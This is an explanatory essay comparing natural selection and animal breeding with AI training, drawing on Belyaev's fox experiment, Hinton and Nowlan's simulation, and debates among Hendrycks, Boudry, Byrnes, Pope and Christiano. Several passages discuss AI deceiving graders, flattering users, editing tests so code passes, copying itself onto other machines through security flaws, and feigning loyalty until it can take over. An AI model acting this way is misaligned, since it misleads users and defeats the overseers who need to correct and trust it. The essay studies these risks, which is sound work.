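Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that markets and military rivalry provide the selection that training lacks. Companies adapt AI agents to different jobs, which creates variation. They build new agents from old designs, data and code, so features carry over. Customers and competitors then adopt or imitate some agents more than others. In his example, most companies instruct their agents not to break the law, but a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught. That agent has more options, so it outperforms the others and its design spreads.

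Boudry and Friederich accept that the market selects, but they disagree with Hendrycks about what it selects for. Hendrycks illustrates the tendency toward selfishness with male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother then mates again sooner. These killings account for about a quarter of cub deaths. But the explanation requires males that compete to father cubs, and AI agents don't compete for customers in that way. Market success is relative, as reproductive success is, but the competition is mainly between companies, whose products can win by being cheap, accurate or obedient.

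The definition of selfishness also affects how alarming the conclusion is. Hendrycks counts behaviour as selfish if it helps an AI spread at the expense of others, whatever the AI intends, so an agent that takes over somebody's job will often qualify. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also includes AI that helps people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand, since this reduces human control. Markets may well favour selfishness in this sense, which concerns an AI's effects on people and doesn't require a drive to dominate them.

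Competition can even make products safer. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where passengers avoid airlines they consider dangerous. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They say nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards. They concede that AI has many more uses than either technology and that engineers understand it less well. Plane crashes are also easier to notice than misleading answers from a chatbot, which a user may never discover.

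Selection also continues after a company releases a model. The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels object that a company may select for docility while later users select for engagement, virality or the ability to evade filters. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that this is still breeding, but with many breeders. He compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive, where the harm is real but comes from what people want. He adds that breeders with different tastes should produce many kinds of AI instead of one domineering kind.

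His answer works fairly well for dominance, because few users want a chatbot that dominates them. It works less well for traits that users reward without meaning to. Hendrycks notes that a product can spread merely by appearing useful. The closest evolved counterpart is sexual display. Peahens choose mates partly by their tails, so impressive tails spread. Similarly, users who choose chatbots by how pleasant the answers feel can make flattery spread. Display depends on choosers who respond to appearances, and the market restores them, but it only resembles the conditions in which dominance evolves.

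Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, denies that even deception by a chatbot has an evolutionary basis. When an insect's disguise fools a bird, the genes for the disguise spread, but Boudry argues that a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. He quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures rather than on "whole systems facing survival pressures". But deception can spread through a model's behaviour by a similar feedback loop, even if the model has no stake in its own survival. If an answer fools a grader during post-training, it earns reward, and the update changes the parameters to make similar answers more likely.

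### Copies that spread without permission

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry raised a more direct possibility, "evolvable AI", in the journal *PNAS* in April 2026. In their abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, they define it as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They separate breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls.

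Ecosystem selection already happens in sealed digital environments. In one called Tierra, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry reports that parasites evolved there, followed by parasites of the parasites, along with deception, arms races and frequency-dependent selection. Tierra has a full population of competitors, so each program's success depends on what the others do, and no person sets a target. These effects therefore don't require biology or much intelligence.

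The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system for evolving coding agents, is a less clear case. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result on programming problems. Müller and his co-authors see this as a step toward an ecosystem, partly because the agents become better at modifying their own code. Boudry replies that human-designed tests largely determine which agents have descendants. He is right, and this is the feature that matters for dominance. The system has variation and inheritance, but its agents don't fight over anything. An agent's test score depends on whether its code works, so it can't raise that score by intimidating another agent.

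The two sides disagree about how stable human control is. In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the biologists argue that farmers bred animals for traits that didn't threaten human control, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it deceive people and escape. They add that any imperfect control of reproduction will select for ways around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But chess programs are a narrow test, because nothing they learn about chess would help them copy themselves or mislead an engineer.

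Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, and that a limited number of tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without an explicit prompt, and in which language models exploited security flaws to copy themselves onto other machines. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but argue that the abilities make an ecosystem scenario possible.

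Copying alone doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection. For example, a thousand identical copies that engineers delete within a day don't evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore want regulators to measure how evolvable a whole deployed system is, as well as how capable or deceptive its model is.

Boudry agrees that escaped AI systems could evolve selfish traits if they reproduced without supervision, and he thinks such an escape will probably happen. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI helping the defenders. This comparison may understate the danger, because an AI that can write code might redesign itself, which most computer viruses don't do. But Boudry and Friederich point out that an AI that planned its own changes would also be less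 like an animal under blind selection. Evolved traits would then be a poorer guide to its behavior.

If copies evolved in the open, they would compete for computing power, and selection would favour those that spread fast and resisted deletion, but not necessarily those with a drive for dominance. Bacteria and viruses have competed for billions of years without seeking rank, and the rabies virus manipulates its hosts without having a psychology. A drive for dominance would be more likely if the copies met repeatedly, recognised one another and gained resources by making others back down.

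Altruism could also return. In a mixed population, two exact copies have a relatedness (*r*) of 1, so Hamilton's rule would favour any help that raises a copy's fitness more than it lowers the giver's. That help would go to other copies, not to people. Reciprocity could extend cooperation to people, but only while the systems still needed something from them.

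## Natural selection, selective breeding and a training target chosen by people

AI copies spreading in the open would face selection that nobody had set up. In ordinary training, by contrast, developers choose the target. They pick the loss, the text, the tasks and the graders, and they can change any of these when they dislike the result. In natural selection, no one chose the environments in which humans evolved, and no one adjusted human desires when contraception separated sex from reproduction.

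Selective breeding works by the same mechanism as natural selection, but people choose the target, as they do in AI training. This difference from natural selection therefore doesn't come from gradient descent, and selective breeding is a good test of how much the choice of target matters.

| | Natural selection | Selective breeding | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Surviving offspring | Whatever the breeder wants in a parent | A loss or reward that developers choose |
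| Who sets up the surroundings | Nobody | Mostly the breeder | Developers |
| Source of new variants | Mutation and the reshuffling of genes | The same | Gradient steps |
| Remedy for an unwanted trait | None, unless it reduces reproduction | Breed from other animals | Change the data or reward, or return to an earlier version |

### What a chosen target can correct

Quintin Pope uses this difference to challenge one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples, the human taste for ice cream. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he points out that the ancestral environment contained no ice cream, so evolution could not select against a desire for it. But developers can include the equivalent of ice cream in training and penalise a model for choosing it.

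How much this helps depends on what the developers can recognise. Take the chatbot that could learn either to help its users or merely to please them, because both desires earn the same reward. Suppose that each task pays 1 or 0, and that the developers add tasks on which the helpful answer and the pleasing one differ, until these make up a share *d* of the total. On those tasks, the grader mistakenly rewards the pleasing answer instead of the helpful one with probability *e*. On average, the helpful chatbot now earns more than the pleasing one by

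d(1 − 2e)

If *d* is 10 percent and *e* is 20 percent, the helpful chatbot is ahead by 0.06 per task. If *e* is 60 percent, it is behind by 0.02, and training favours flattery. A third desire might lead to the helpful answer on all the tasks, including the new ones, and to something else after release, in which case training wouldn't penalise it.

### Breeding humans for friendliness

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), calls natural selection a "relatively weak analogy" for training, mainly because people can deliberately shape training. He prefers the analogy of animal breeding. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility (accepting correction from others) would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully,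 he expects it would plausibly break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

The claim covers creatures with roughly human abilities in roughly the situations humans face now. Christiano argues that the comparison with evolution makes AI safety look harder than it is, though he still thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of disempowering humanity. The comparison misleads partly because docility is a simpler target than inclusive fitness. An animal can be docile without understanding docility, whereas ancestral humans would have needed the concept of inclusive fitness to pursue it.

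Nobody has run this programme on humans, so the evidence has to come from other animals.

### The farm foxes

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began to breed silver foxes for tameness and nothing else. *Early Canid Domestication*, by his colleague Lyudmila Trut (1999), reports that the experiment started with 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Once a month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. Experimenters scored the foxes at seven or eight months. Foxes in the lowest class fled or bit, those in the middle class tolerated handling, and those in the top class wagged their tails and whined. In the years before Trut wrote, the staff bred only 4 or 5 percent of the males and about 20 percent of the females. They didn't train the foxes and kept human contact short, so that any change would come from genes.

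This is very strong selection. Trut's group estimated that genes account for about 35 percent of the variation in how defensively foxes react to an experimenter. If tameness follows a bell curve, the tamest 5 percent of males average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean and the tamest 20 percent of females about 1.4, so the parents average about 1.7. If the pups inherit 35 percent of that advantage, each generation is about 0.6 standard deviations tamer than the last. At that rate, the average fox would be tamer than 99 percent of the founders after four generations, although strong selection usually reduces the variation and slows the response.

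By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do, so the researchers added a "domesticated elite" class. These foxes made up 2 percent of that generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut reports that their share rose to 18 percent in the tenth generation, 35 percent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 percent by 1999, after 30 to 35 generations and 45,000 foxes.

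The selection seems to have changed how the foxes felt about people as well as how they acted. Ordinary pups begin to show fear at six weeks, but the tame ones began at nine weeks or later, and their stress hormones also rose later. This gives some reason to hope that selecting for friendly behaviour produces real friendliness, although a capable AI might work out what the test is for and pretend, which a fox can't do. The friendliness was also specific to humans. When handlers tested tame pups in groups, the pups snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for attention.

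*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced the founders of Belyaev's experiment to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred foxes since the 1880s. Most foxes refused to breed in captivity at first, and mothers often ate their young, so calmer animals probably left more descendants. Lord and colleagues found no record of farmers deliberately breeding for friendliness, but the island's foxes were unusually friendly, and a 1922 photograph shows a fur promoter holding one. He supplied 65 pairs to Russia in 1928. *Being a Dog*, a review of dog domestication, goes further and describes more than 50 generations of selection for docility before the experiment. Trut herself wrote that the founders were tamer than wild foxes, although popular accounts often say that Belyaev started with wild ones.

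The criticism undermines the idea that ten generations of breeding can turn a wild animal into a pet. When Belyaev tried the same thing with wild river otters, few of them bred and he gave up. But the unselected farm foxes came from the same Canadian stock as the tame ones, so their shared origin doesn't explain why the two groups now behave so differently. Belyaev's programme worked mostly by concentrating variation that the population already had. By analogy, the success of post-training might depend heavily on what the model already learned in pretraining.

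### Traits that come along with the chosen one

Selection on one trait often changes others, which biologists call a correlated response. The genetic covariances in the Lande equation account for this effect. If tameness and white fur vary together, a breeder who selects only for tameness also gets whiter foxes. Two traits can vary together because one gene affects both (pleiotropy) or because two genes lie close together on a chromosome and tend to be inherited together (linkage).

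Belyaev expected such effects because he thought that selecting for tameness would alter genes that regulate hormones and brain chemistry, and that these genes would affect much of the body as it developed. Between the eighth and tenth generations, Trut's group began to see foxes with white patches, followed by floppy ears and curled tails. After 15 to 20 generations, some foxes had shorter legs or misaligned jaws.

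The foxes are weaker evidence for correlated responses than for tameness. Lord and colleagues report white patches in 12 percent of the selected foxes and 1 percent of the unselected ones, curled tails in 9 percent and 1 percent, and ears that were slow to stand up in 0.23 percent and 0.17 percent. White patches and late-rising ears had already appeared on Prince Edward Island, and the researchers found no data on whether the tamest individuals were the most likely to have them. Both populations were also small enough for chance alone to produce large differences. Kistner, Zink and colleagues (2021) measured 73 skulls for *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* and found that the tame and unselected foxes barely differed from each other, but both differed clearly from wild foxes. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a published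 reply to Lord and colleagues, accepts some of their points about the foxes' origins but calls their criteria for a domestication trait too strict.

The evidence for correlated responses doesn't depend on the fox data. Breeders of pugs and bulldogs wanted flat faces and also got dogs that struggle to breathe. A possible parallel in AI is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. Correlated responses are a good reason to check traits that nobody selected for, but those traits may be good or bad.

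### How well breeding matches training

The case for comparing training to selective breeding instead of evolution rests on the conditions in which selection happens, as well as on the breeder's intentions. People selected dogs that behaved well in the homes, fields and yards where they kept them, not dogs that could spread their genes in every possible environment. Training similarly shapes a model through particular tasks. Whether dogs turned out friendly is therefore a more informative test than whether they want as many puppies as possible. By that standard, breeding has done fairly well. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting stress hormones than wolves, and the breeds that attack people unprovoked are mostly those that people bred for aggression.

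AI developers have some advantages over breeders. A breeder has to wait for a useful variant to turn up, whereas gradient descent makes targeted changes to a model's parameters. A dog's genome also has no obvious way to encode an idea such as "what people want from a companion". A language model can explain that idea in detail, although this doesn't mean that its goal is to provide what people want.

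Other differences between selective breeding and AI training are more worrying. Even a friendly dog might be dangerous if it were made superintelligent. It might love its owners and still replace humanity with creatures that enjoyed throwing sticks all day. Breeders also start with a familiar animal whose traits vary in fairly predictable ways, whereas a neural network might vary in ways nobody thinks to check. Tigers, for example, evolved a coat that is conspicuous to humans because their prey can't easily tell orange from green. Developers' tests may similarly miss traits that would be obvious to a different observer.

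The tiger example suggests that traits that aren't tested for can take any form, but neural networks have a simplicity bias, meaning that training tends to find simpler solutions among those that score equally well. Developers can also supply billions of examples, far more than any breeder could. These advantages make some strange outcomes less likely, but the simplest solution that fits the data may still differ from what the developers intended.

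### MacAskill's list and two replies to it

The philosopher William MacAskill, reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objected that evolution wasn't trying to make creatures that would maximise inclusive fitness in new environments. AI developers do try to make systems that behave well in new situations, and he listed four advantages they have. They can:

- observe an AI in a very wide range of environments, including ones they design to provoke bad behaviour
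- shape an individual mind in detail during training, instead of choosing among minds built by randomly varying genomes
- look inside the model with interpretability tools, at least to a limited extent
- train away from a general desire to replicate or gain power, which evolution strongly rewarded.

A fox breeder has the first and last of these advantages but can't rewrite a fox's brain or read its motives. The last advantage is directly relevant to dominance, because a developer can choose not to reward winning contests, or can penalise it. It also makes friendliness easier to obtain, since natural selection favoured friendship only where it helped reproduction, while developers can reward friendliness in any situation. Both advantages still depend on graders who can tell friendliness from a good imitation.

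Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, agrees in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that engineers have many tools that evolution lacked, but he thinks they are very unlikely to be enough if companies race to build superintelligence. He also restates the book's argument without evolution, saying that training for success tends to create many internal drives that balance out during training, that current models already have strange and conflicting drives, and that developers' fixes tend to hide the causes. His example is a model whose safeguards fail as soon as the user switches to Portuguese. Objections to the comparison with evolution don't affect this version of the argument, but it needs evidence about AI systems. MacAskill, who puts the risk of AI taking over at 1 to 10 percent, asks how anyone can be so confident that present work, even with help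 from advanced AI, won't be enough.

A second reply separates one training run from the whole process of developing an AI. On this reading, the book uses evolution only to show that, even within a single run, the link between training and the resulting desires is complicated and poorly understood. It argues separately that many of these complications are hard to find and fix, and that some appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs. MacAskill's first and third advantages would help developers find problems and the other two would help fix them, but none of the four shows that the result of a single run is predictable.

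The distinction is useful but not clear-cut. Developers can include varied environments and penalties for power-seeking within a single training run. Companies also release the product of the whole process, so the danger depends on the whole process. In the sixth generation of Belyaev's foxes, only about 2 percent of pups were elite, yet repeated testing and selection eventually made most pups elite. The programme succeeded because its test could detect the trait Belyaev wanted. If an AI's worst traits appear only after testing ends, repeating the process will not remove them.

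### Power that no breeder can test

Technology gave humans far more options than their ancestors had. An AI's options might expand in a similar way, from answering questions to having a real chance of escaping human control. A breeder can watch a fox in a cage and in an enclosure, but developers can't safely give an AI a real chance to take over the world to see whether it would. Giving it power gradually may not help either, since a disloyal general who receives one battalion at a time can act loyal until he has enough of them to rebel. A simulated chance to take over is informative only if the AI believes it is real.

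Cold Takes' *AI safety seems hard to measure* calls this the King Lear problem, after Shakespeare's king, who had to judge his daughters by how they treated him while he still held power. Breeding has this problem as much as evolution does, and choosing a target doesn't solve it.

Christiano's partial answer is that he sees no reason for training to involve one drastic jump from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training as intelligence gradually increases. In his breeding example, the breeders improve along with the population. Gradual training helps with changes in ability, but the opportunity to overpower people can still arrive suddenly, because even with smooth progress an AI will at some point be able to do so for the first time. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that developers have to get that first critical attempt right, but disagrees about how much they can learn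 from experiments and failures beforehand.

Over the years, several of the foxes escaped from the farm for days, and Trut reports that all of them eventually returned. She adds that they probably couldn't have survived in the wild, so their return is weak evidence of how an animal would behave if it no longer needed its keepers.

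## Selecting a learning rule versus adjusting a model's parameters

A breeder chooses which foxes have pups, but each pup still has to grow a brain and learn from its own experience. Natural selection shapes behaviour through the same steps, and learning produces most of what an adult knows and much of what it wants. Gradient descent skips these steps because it directly changes the parameters that produce a model's behaviour.

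Some critics of predicting AI traits from evolved ones conclude that training may have more in common with what happens in one person's brain between birth and adulthood than with human evolution. If so, the way people acquire their tastes and loyalties is a better guide to what AI systems will want than evolution is.

### How a person comes to want ice cream

A liking for ice cream forms in three stages:

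1. Over many generations, natural selection favours genes that make sugar rewarding, because ancestors who sought out ripe fruit and honey got more energy and left more children.
2. In each child, those genes build sweet receptors on the tongue and a circuit that turns their signal into a reward, especially when the child is hungry. Other genes build a learning rule, which strengthens whatever the child did just before a reward.
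3. The child eats ice cream, the circuit produces a reward, and the learning rule makes the child more eager to eat ice cream again.

No gene specifies ice cream, and people who have never come across it don't want it, even though they have the same receptors and circuit as people who do.

A very simple model of learning shows which stage controls what. Let *V* be how much the child values ice cream, *r* the reward from eating it, and *a* the speed of learning. After each serving,

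new V = V + a·(r − V)

If *r* is 1 and *a* is 0.3, a child who starts at zero values ice cream at 0.3 after one serving, 0.51 after two and 0.83 after five. Genes largely set *r* and *a* before the child first eats ice cream, and natural selection can change them only from one generation to the next. Learning changes *V*, the value the child places on ice cream, but *V* disappears when the person dies, and the next child starts from zero. When engineers train an AI by reinforcement learning, they choose the counterparts of *r* and *a*, and the training run changes the counterpart of *V*.

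Contraception has a similar explanation. Genes made sex rewarding whether or not a pregnancy follows, so once people understood conception, they could keep the reward and prevent the pregnancy. This differs from ice cream, which is a new and stronger trigger for an old reward, because contraception removes the result that made natural selection favour the reward.

### Three ways to match evolution with training

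People match these stages with AI development in at least three ways. The usual mapping, which the earlier sections mostly used, treats evolution as training. Byrnes's mapping treats a human lifetime as training. A third treats evolution as pretraining and a human lifetime as in-context learning, in which a model adapts as it reads its prompt.

| | Evolution as training | Lifetime as training | Evolution as pretraining |
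|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpart of natural selection | The training run | The programmers' choice of architecture and reward | Pretraining |
| Counterpart of a lifetime's learning | No exact counterpart | The training run | In-context learning |
| Counterpart of ice cream | Something the model first meets after release | Something that earned reward during training | Something the model first meets in a prompt |

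The mappings lead to different predictions about proxy desires. Suppose developers reward a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests, and the released model edits the tests instead of fixing the program.

If training corresponds to evolution, the model learned to pursue passing tests because they went together with good code throughout training, and it found an easier way to pass them only after release. If training corresponds to a lifetime, the model most likely edited tests sometimes during training and earned reward for it, just as a child eats ice cream and enjoys it. The developers could then have found the problem in their own records. If pretraining corresponds to evolution, the model may have started a long task without the habit, picked it up because its score rose whenever it edited the tests, and lost it when the task ended.

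The mappings also lead to different predictions about an AI analogue of contraception. If evolution corresponds to training, a model that becomes clever enough may notice that it can get its proxy without the result its developers wanted. If a lifetime corresponds to training, this should happen mainly where the reward failed to track the result, because a reward that disappeared whenever the result was missing would have trained the model not to pursue the proxy alone. If evolution corresponds to pretraining, the model could start doing this partway through a single long task, when it works out something new about its situation.

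In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope objects to the common description of modern humans as a trained system in an unfamiliar environment. He argues that each person alive today is a new training run, which takes place in the modern environment and continues for life. Ancient and modern humans therefore resemble two models trained with the same code on different data, and it would be unsurprising if two such models had different goals.

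### Byrnes's argument from engineering

The case for treating a lifetime as training began as an argument about how engineers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn to do almost any mental task. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes says the comparison with evolution requires three things. People must run an automatic search that produces an inner algorithm. The search must do the real design work, so that the people can't tell how the result functions. And the inner algorithm must be intelligent by itself, without the search continuing to edit it. Human brains meet this last condition, since people can answer a hard question without waiting for their descendants to evolve.

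Byrnes expects AGI to lack at least one of the three. Engineers who take ideas from nature seldom rerun evolution. The Wright brothers, for example, studied soaring birds but designed their aeroplane themselves. People also invented the well-known learning algorithms themselves. Byrnes thinks this makes sense, because automatic search suits programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. One run of a learning algorithm can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and the principles are simple enough for people to work out.

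The length of each run also limits what a search could discover. If the inner learner has to build up its knowledge of the world from nothing, as a baby does, Byrnes expects a run to take at least weeks and quite possibly more than a year. If each run took a month and showed only whether one version beat the last, ten years of runs would yield 120 yes-or-no answers. That might be enough to tune some settings but not to invent a new kind of learner. The programmers could save time by carrying knowledge over from one version to the next, but then they would have to design the form in which the system stores it, so people would do most of the designing in either case.

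Byrnes adds that an algorithm nobody understands will probably run slowly. If the algorithm needs to sort a list and the programmers didn't foresee this, the search may build a sorting routine out of matrix multiplications, which would be far slower than ordinary code. A team that understood its own design would therefore have an advantage.

Byrnes considered the weakest point in his argument to be the possibility that a search could produce a model that already knows a great deal and can also keep learning without further help. He doubted this for two reasons. A model that already understands biology has little need to learn from the biology textbook in front of it, so training might reward knowing things at the expense of learning them. Developers would also have to solve the same problem twice, once in the training algorithm and again inside the model.

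Language models have gone a long way in this direction, partly because of the nature of text. A model can store the fact that Paris is in France, but to predict the end of an unfamiliar story, it has to learn details such as the characters' names from the beginning of that story. Predicting text therefore rewards both storing facts and learning from the text at hand. Byrnes's argument still explains why people write training algorithms instead of evolving them, but he underestimated how much learning could take place inside the trained model.

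Byrnes's argument also doesn't show which traits to expect. He wrote that he had no idea which kind of AGI would be easier to make safe.

### Pope's argument about values

Pope applies the same mapping to values. He holds that learning within a human lifetime is much more informative about AI than the gap between human values and inclusive fitness. The argument has four main premises:

1. Natural selection acted on reward circuits and learning rules, never directly on anyone's values. If we knew a person's circuits, learning rule and experiences, it wouldn't help us predict their values to learn what evolution had selected for.
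2. Training changes the parameters behind a model's choices, much as learning changes the connections in a brain. It doesn't have to work through a genome.
3. Human learning offers far more evidence. Billions of people are learning now, and researchers can observe them and run experiments, whereas the human species evolved once, under conditions that nobody can go back and measure.
4. Evolution never had a chance to make people value inclusive fitness. No ancestral human had the concept, so none could value it more than another did, and selection can't favour a trait that doesn't vary.

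Human values seem less mysterious if we look at people's lifetimes instead of evolution. People tend to care about the kinds of things they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving a dog probably doesn't want a world without dogs, and would probably feel the same after becoming very powerful. But people don't simply chase reward, since most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure and killed a member of their family.

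The premise about inclusive fitness weakens the comparison with evolution most, because a pretrained language model may already have the concept its developers want it to value. The premise about evidence is weaker because people all have nearly the same reward circuits, so billions of them don't count as billions of independent tests. Their values show how experience matters when the reward system stays roughly fixed, but AI developers also need to know what happens under a very different reward system.

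If a snake with human-level intelligence grew up in a human family and went to school with other children, it would have much the same experiences as they do, but a snake's rewards. It would probably not become as fond of its classmates as a human child would. An AI in training could similarly fail to become fond of people unless its rewards have the same effects as human ones.

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, traces people's most cherished values to innate social drives. A model without similar rewards would lack this route to real friendship, and would also lack an innate craving for status, which is one ordinary route to dominance. Under the lifetime mapping, both traits therefore depend on what developers reward and what the model picks up from its training data, so the mapping doesn't favour friendship over dominance.

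### A designer who leaves for 100,000 years

Byrnes accepts the lifetime mapping but still expects AI to surprise its makers. He replaces evolution with a fictional demigod called Ev, who designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high inclusive fitness. Ev gave them a powerful learning algorithm and some sensible drives, including an aversion to injury and a taste for sugar. She tested the design in Africa and adjusted it until people behaved much as she wanted, then left and came back in 2025.

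Natural selection shaped human appetite and attention, but some people take drugs to change them, and many use hormonal birth control. Some people care about the position of Jupiter or the exact design of a tattoo. Selection favored exploration because it helped people get to know their surroundings, and now people also explore imaginary worlds in video games without leaving the house. Almost nobody wants inclusive fitness for its own sake. If men did, they would pay large sums to donate sperm.

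A more cheerful reading is that humans still like sweet food and sex, still have children, and haven't gone extinct. They may even spread to other planets. Byrnes replies that Ev is fictional, so readers can give her any final goal they like, and whether the outcome satisfies her depends on that goal. His point is that she didn't foresee the result, although she designed the drives and the learning algorithm herself.

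The story also complicates the idea that people like ice cream simply because eating it was rewarding. That is true of each child, but ice cream was available to the child only because earlier people looked for nicer things to eat. Evolution determined what people find rewarding, but not which foods were available to them. AI developers choose both the rewards and the available options during training, so under the lifetime mapping they have a good deal of control. They lose some of it if a system keeps learning after release and creates new options for itself, because its own actions then help determine what it learns from.

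The comparison is unfair to developers in that they can keep watching a system after they release it, while Ev never checked on humans in 100,000 years. Byrnes grants that close supervision would make a big difference. He is less confident in testing before release, because nobody could predict what a person will value in several decades by watching them answer one question.

### When learning changes what evolution selects

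Selection sets up learning, but learning can also change what selection favours, as Hinton and Nowlan showed with a simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987).

Each simulated animal has a small neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one arrangement of them is useful. Each connection has its own gene, which can be correct, incorrect or open. A correct gene sets the connection the right way, an incorrect gene sets it the wrong way, and an open gene leaves it to learning. The animal learns by guessing settings for all its open connections at random, up to 1,000 times, and stops if it finds the right arrangement.

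Turney (1996), in *How to Shift Bias*, gives the details. The population has 1,000 animals, and at the start a quarter of the genes are correct, a quarter incorrect and half open. An animal that succeeds after *i* guesses has a fitness of

1 + 19·(1000 − i)/1000

An animal born with all 20 connections right scores 20. An animal that never succeeds scores 1. Any animal with an incorrect gene also scores 1, because it can't undo the mistake.

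Without learning, fitness is flat except for a single spike. An animal with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none, so selection has nothing to follow. Learning turns the spike into a slope. For an animal with no incorrect genes, the formula gives these averages:

| Open connections | Average guesses needed | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 |
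| 5 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 0 | None | 20 |

Only about three animals in the first generation had no incorrect genes, but they had a chance of learning the answer, so their genes tended to spread. After 50 generations, about 55 percent of genes were correct, 45 percent were still open, and almost none were incorrect. Average fitness was about 11.6. Blind search would have made 50,000 tries in that time, each with roughly a one-in-a-million chance of success, and Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem.

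What an animal learns does not pass into its genes, so learning affects evolution only by changing which animals have more offspring. Yet a skill that every animal once had to learn can gradually become innate, because animals that need fewer tries to learn it have more offspring. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896.

Later work weakened the simulation's conclusion in one respect and strengthened it in another. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) showed that animals that can't learn sometimes solve the problem. When half of all genes were correct at the start, the fully correct genome took over the population in 14 of 100 runs. The paper also found no clear evidence of the Baldwin effect in nature. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (Fontanari and Santos,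 2017) pointed out that the original simulation had shown learning spreading but not instinct replacing it, since so many genes stayed open. In its runs, which continued until every animal was genetically identical, learning raised the chance that the fully correct genome took over from about one in ten million to about one in six with the original settings.

However, Fontanari and Santos found that learning lowers the odds of success when open genes are rare at the start. Learning also helps less when it becomes too easy, because selection to fix the last open connections is then weak. In the table, going from five open connections to none raises fitness by only 0.6. For 20 connections, the best limit was around 256 guesses rather than 1,000.

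These results weaken the claim that evolution selects a learning rule and experience determines the rest. If learned behaviour can become innate, some human wants may come from genes more directly than the taste for ice cream does. Evolution would then be somewhat more like training, although a network with one useful arrangement is far simpler than any animal.

Hinton and Nowlan explain why genes couldn't easily record what an animal has learned, even if biology had some mechanism for it. The body would have to work out which genetic changes would grow a brain that already had the new skill, and the process that turns genes into an adult brain is far too complicated to reverse. Gradient descent avoids this problem because it directly changes the parameters that hold the skill.

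### The case for keeping evolution in the comparison

How well evolution matches training depends partly on how much of the human mind is innate. CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, asked why people compare the two when natural selection shapes the learning rule and gradient descent is itself a learning rule. Byrnes broadly agreed, but replied that another school of thought, which includes Steven Pinker, gives learning within a lifetime a smaller role. Byrnes places Yudkowsky and Soares nearer to that school. If genes specify a good deal of what people fear and want, selection shaped those fears and wants fairly directly, and its failure to produce a desire for inclusive fitness is more relevant to training.

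Byrnes also accepts evolution as a fair example of some basic facts about learning algorithms, for instance that training on a reward needn't produce a system whose goal is to maximise that reward.

The defence of evolution as an analogy for pretraining starts from the idea that each document is a little like a short life. The model picks up names, facts and a style as it reads, then loses all of this at the end, keeping only a slight change to its parameters. In reply to CuriousApe11, the researcher Charlie Steiner suggested that evolution may be a better analogy than human learning for systems that do a lot of meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

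With reasoning models, training looks more like evolution shaping a brain than it did with earlier language models. Before answering, these models write out a long chain of thought in which they try approaches, find mistakes and change course. Developers often reward only the final answer. Training therefore adjusts the parameters, while the model does its own long search before each answer.

Pope wrote that to repeat the human leap in ability, developers would have to create an inner optimizer whose objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process gets, and let it run without supervision. He thought no sensible developer would do this. Long chains of thought on hard problems partly meet all three conditions.

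Several differences remain. Gradient descent can change how likely a model is to repeat any particular step in its reasoning, while genes can't record what an animal saw or thought. A reasoning model also starts each problem with everything it learned in pretraining, including a detailed picture of what people value, whereas a baby starts with very little knowledge. Developers can also read the chain of thought as long as the model writes it in ordinary language. They would lose this ability if models came to reason in internal numbers instead.

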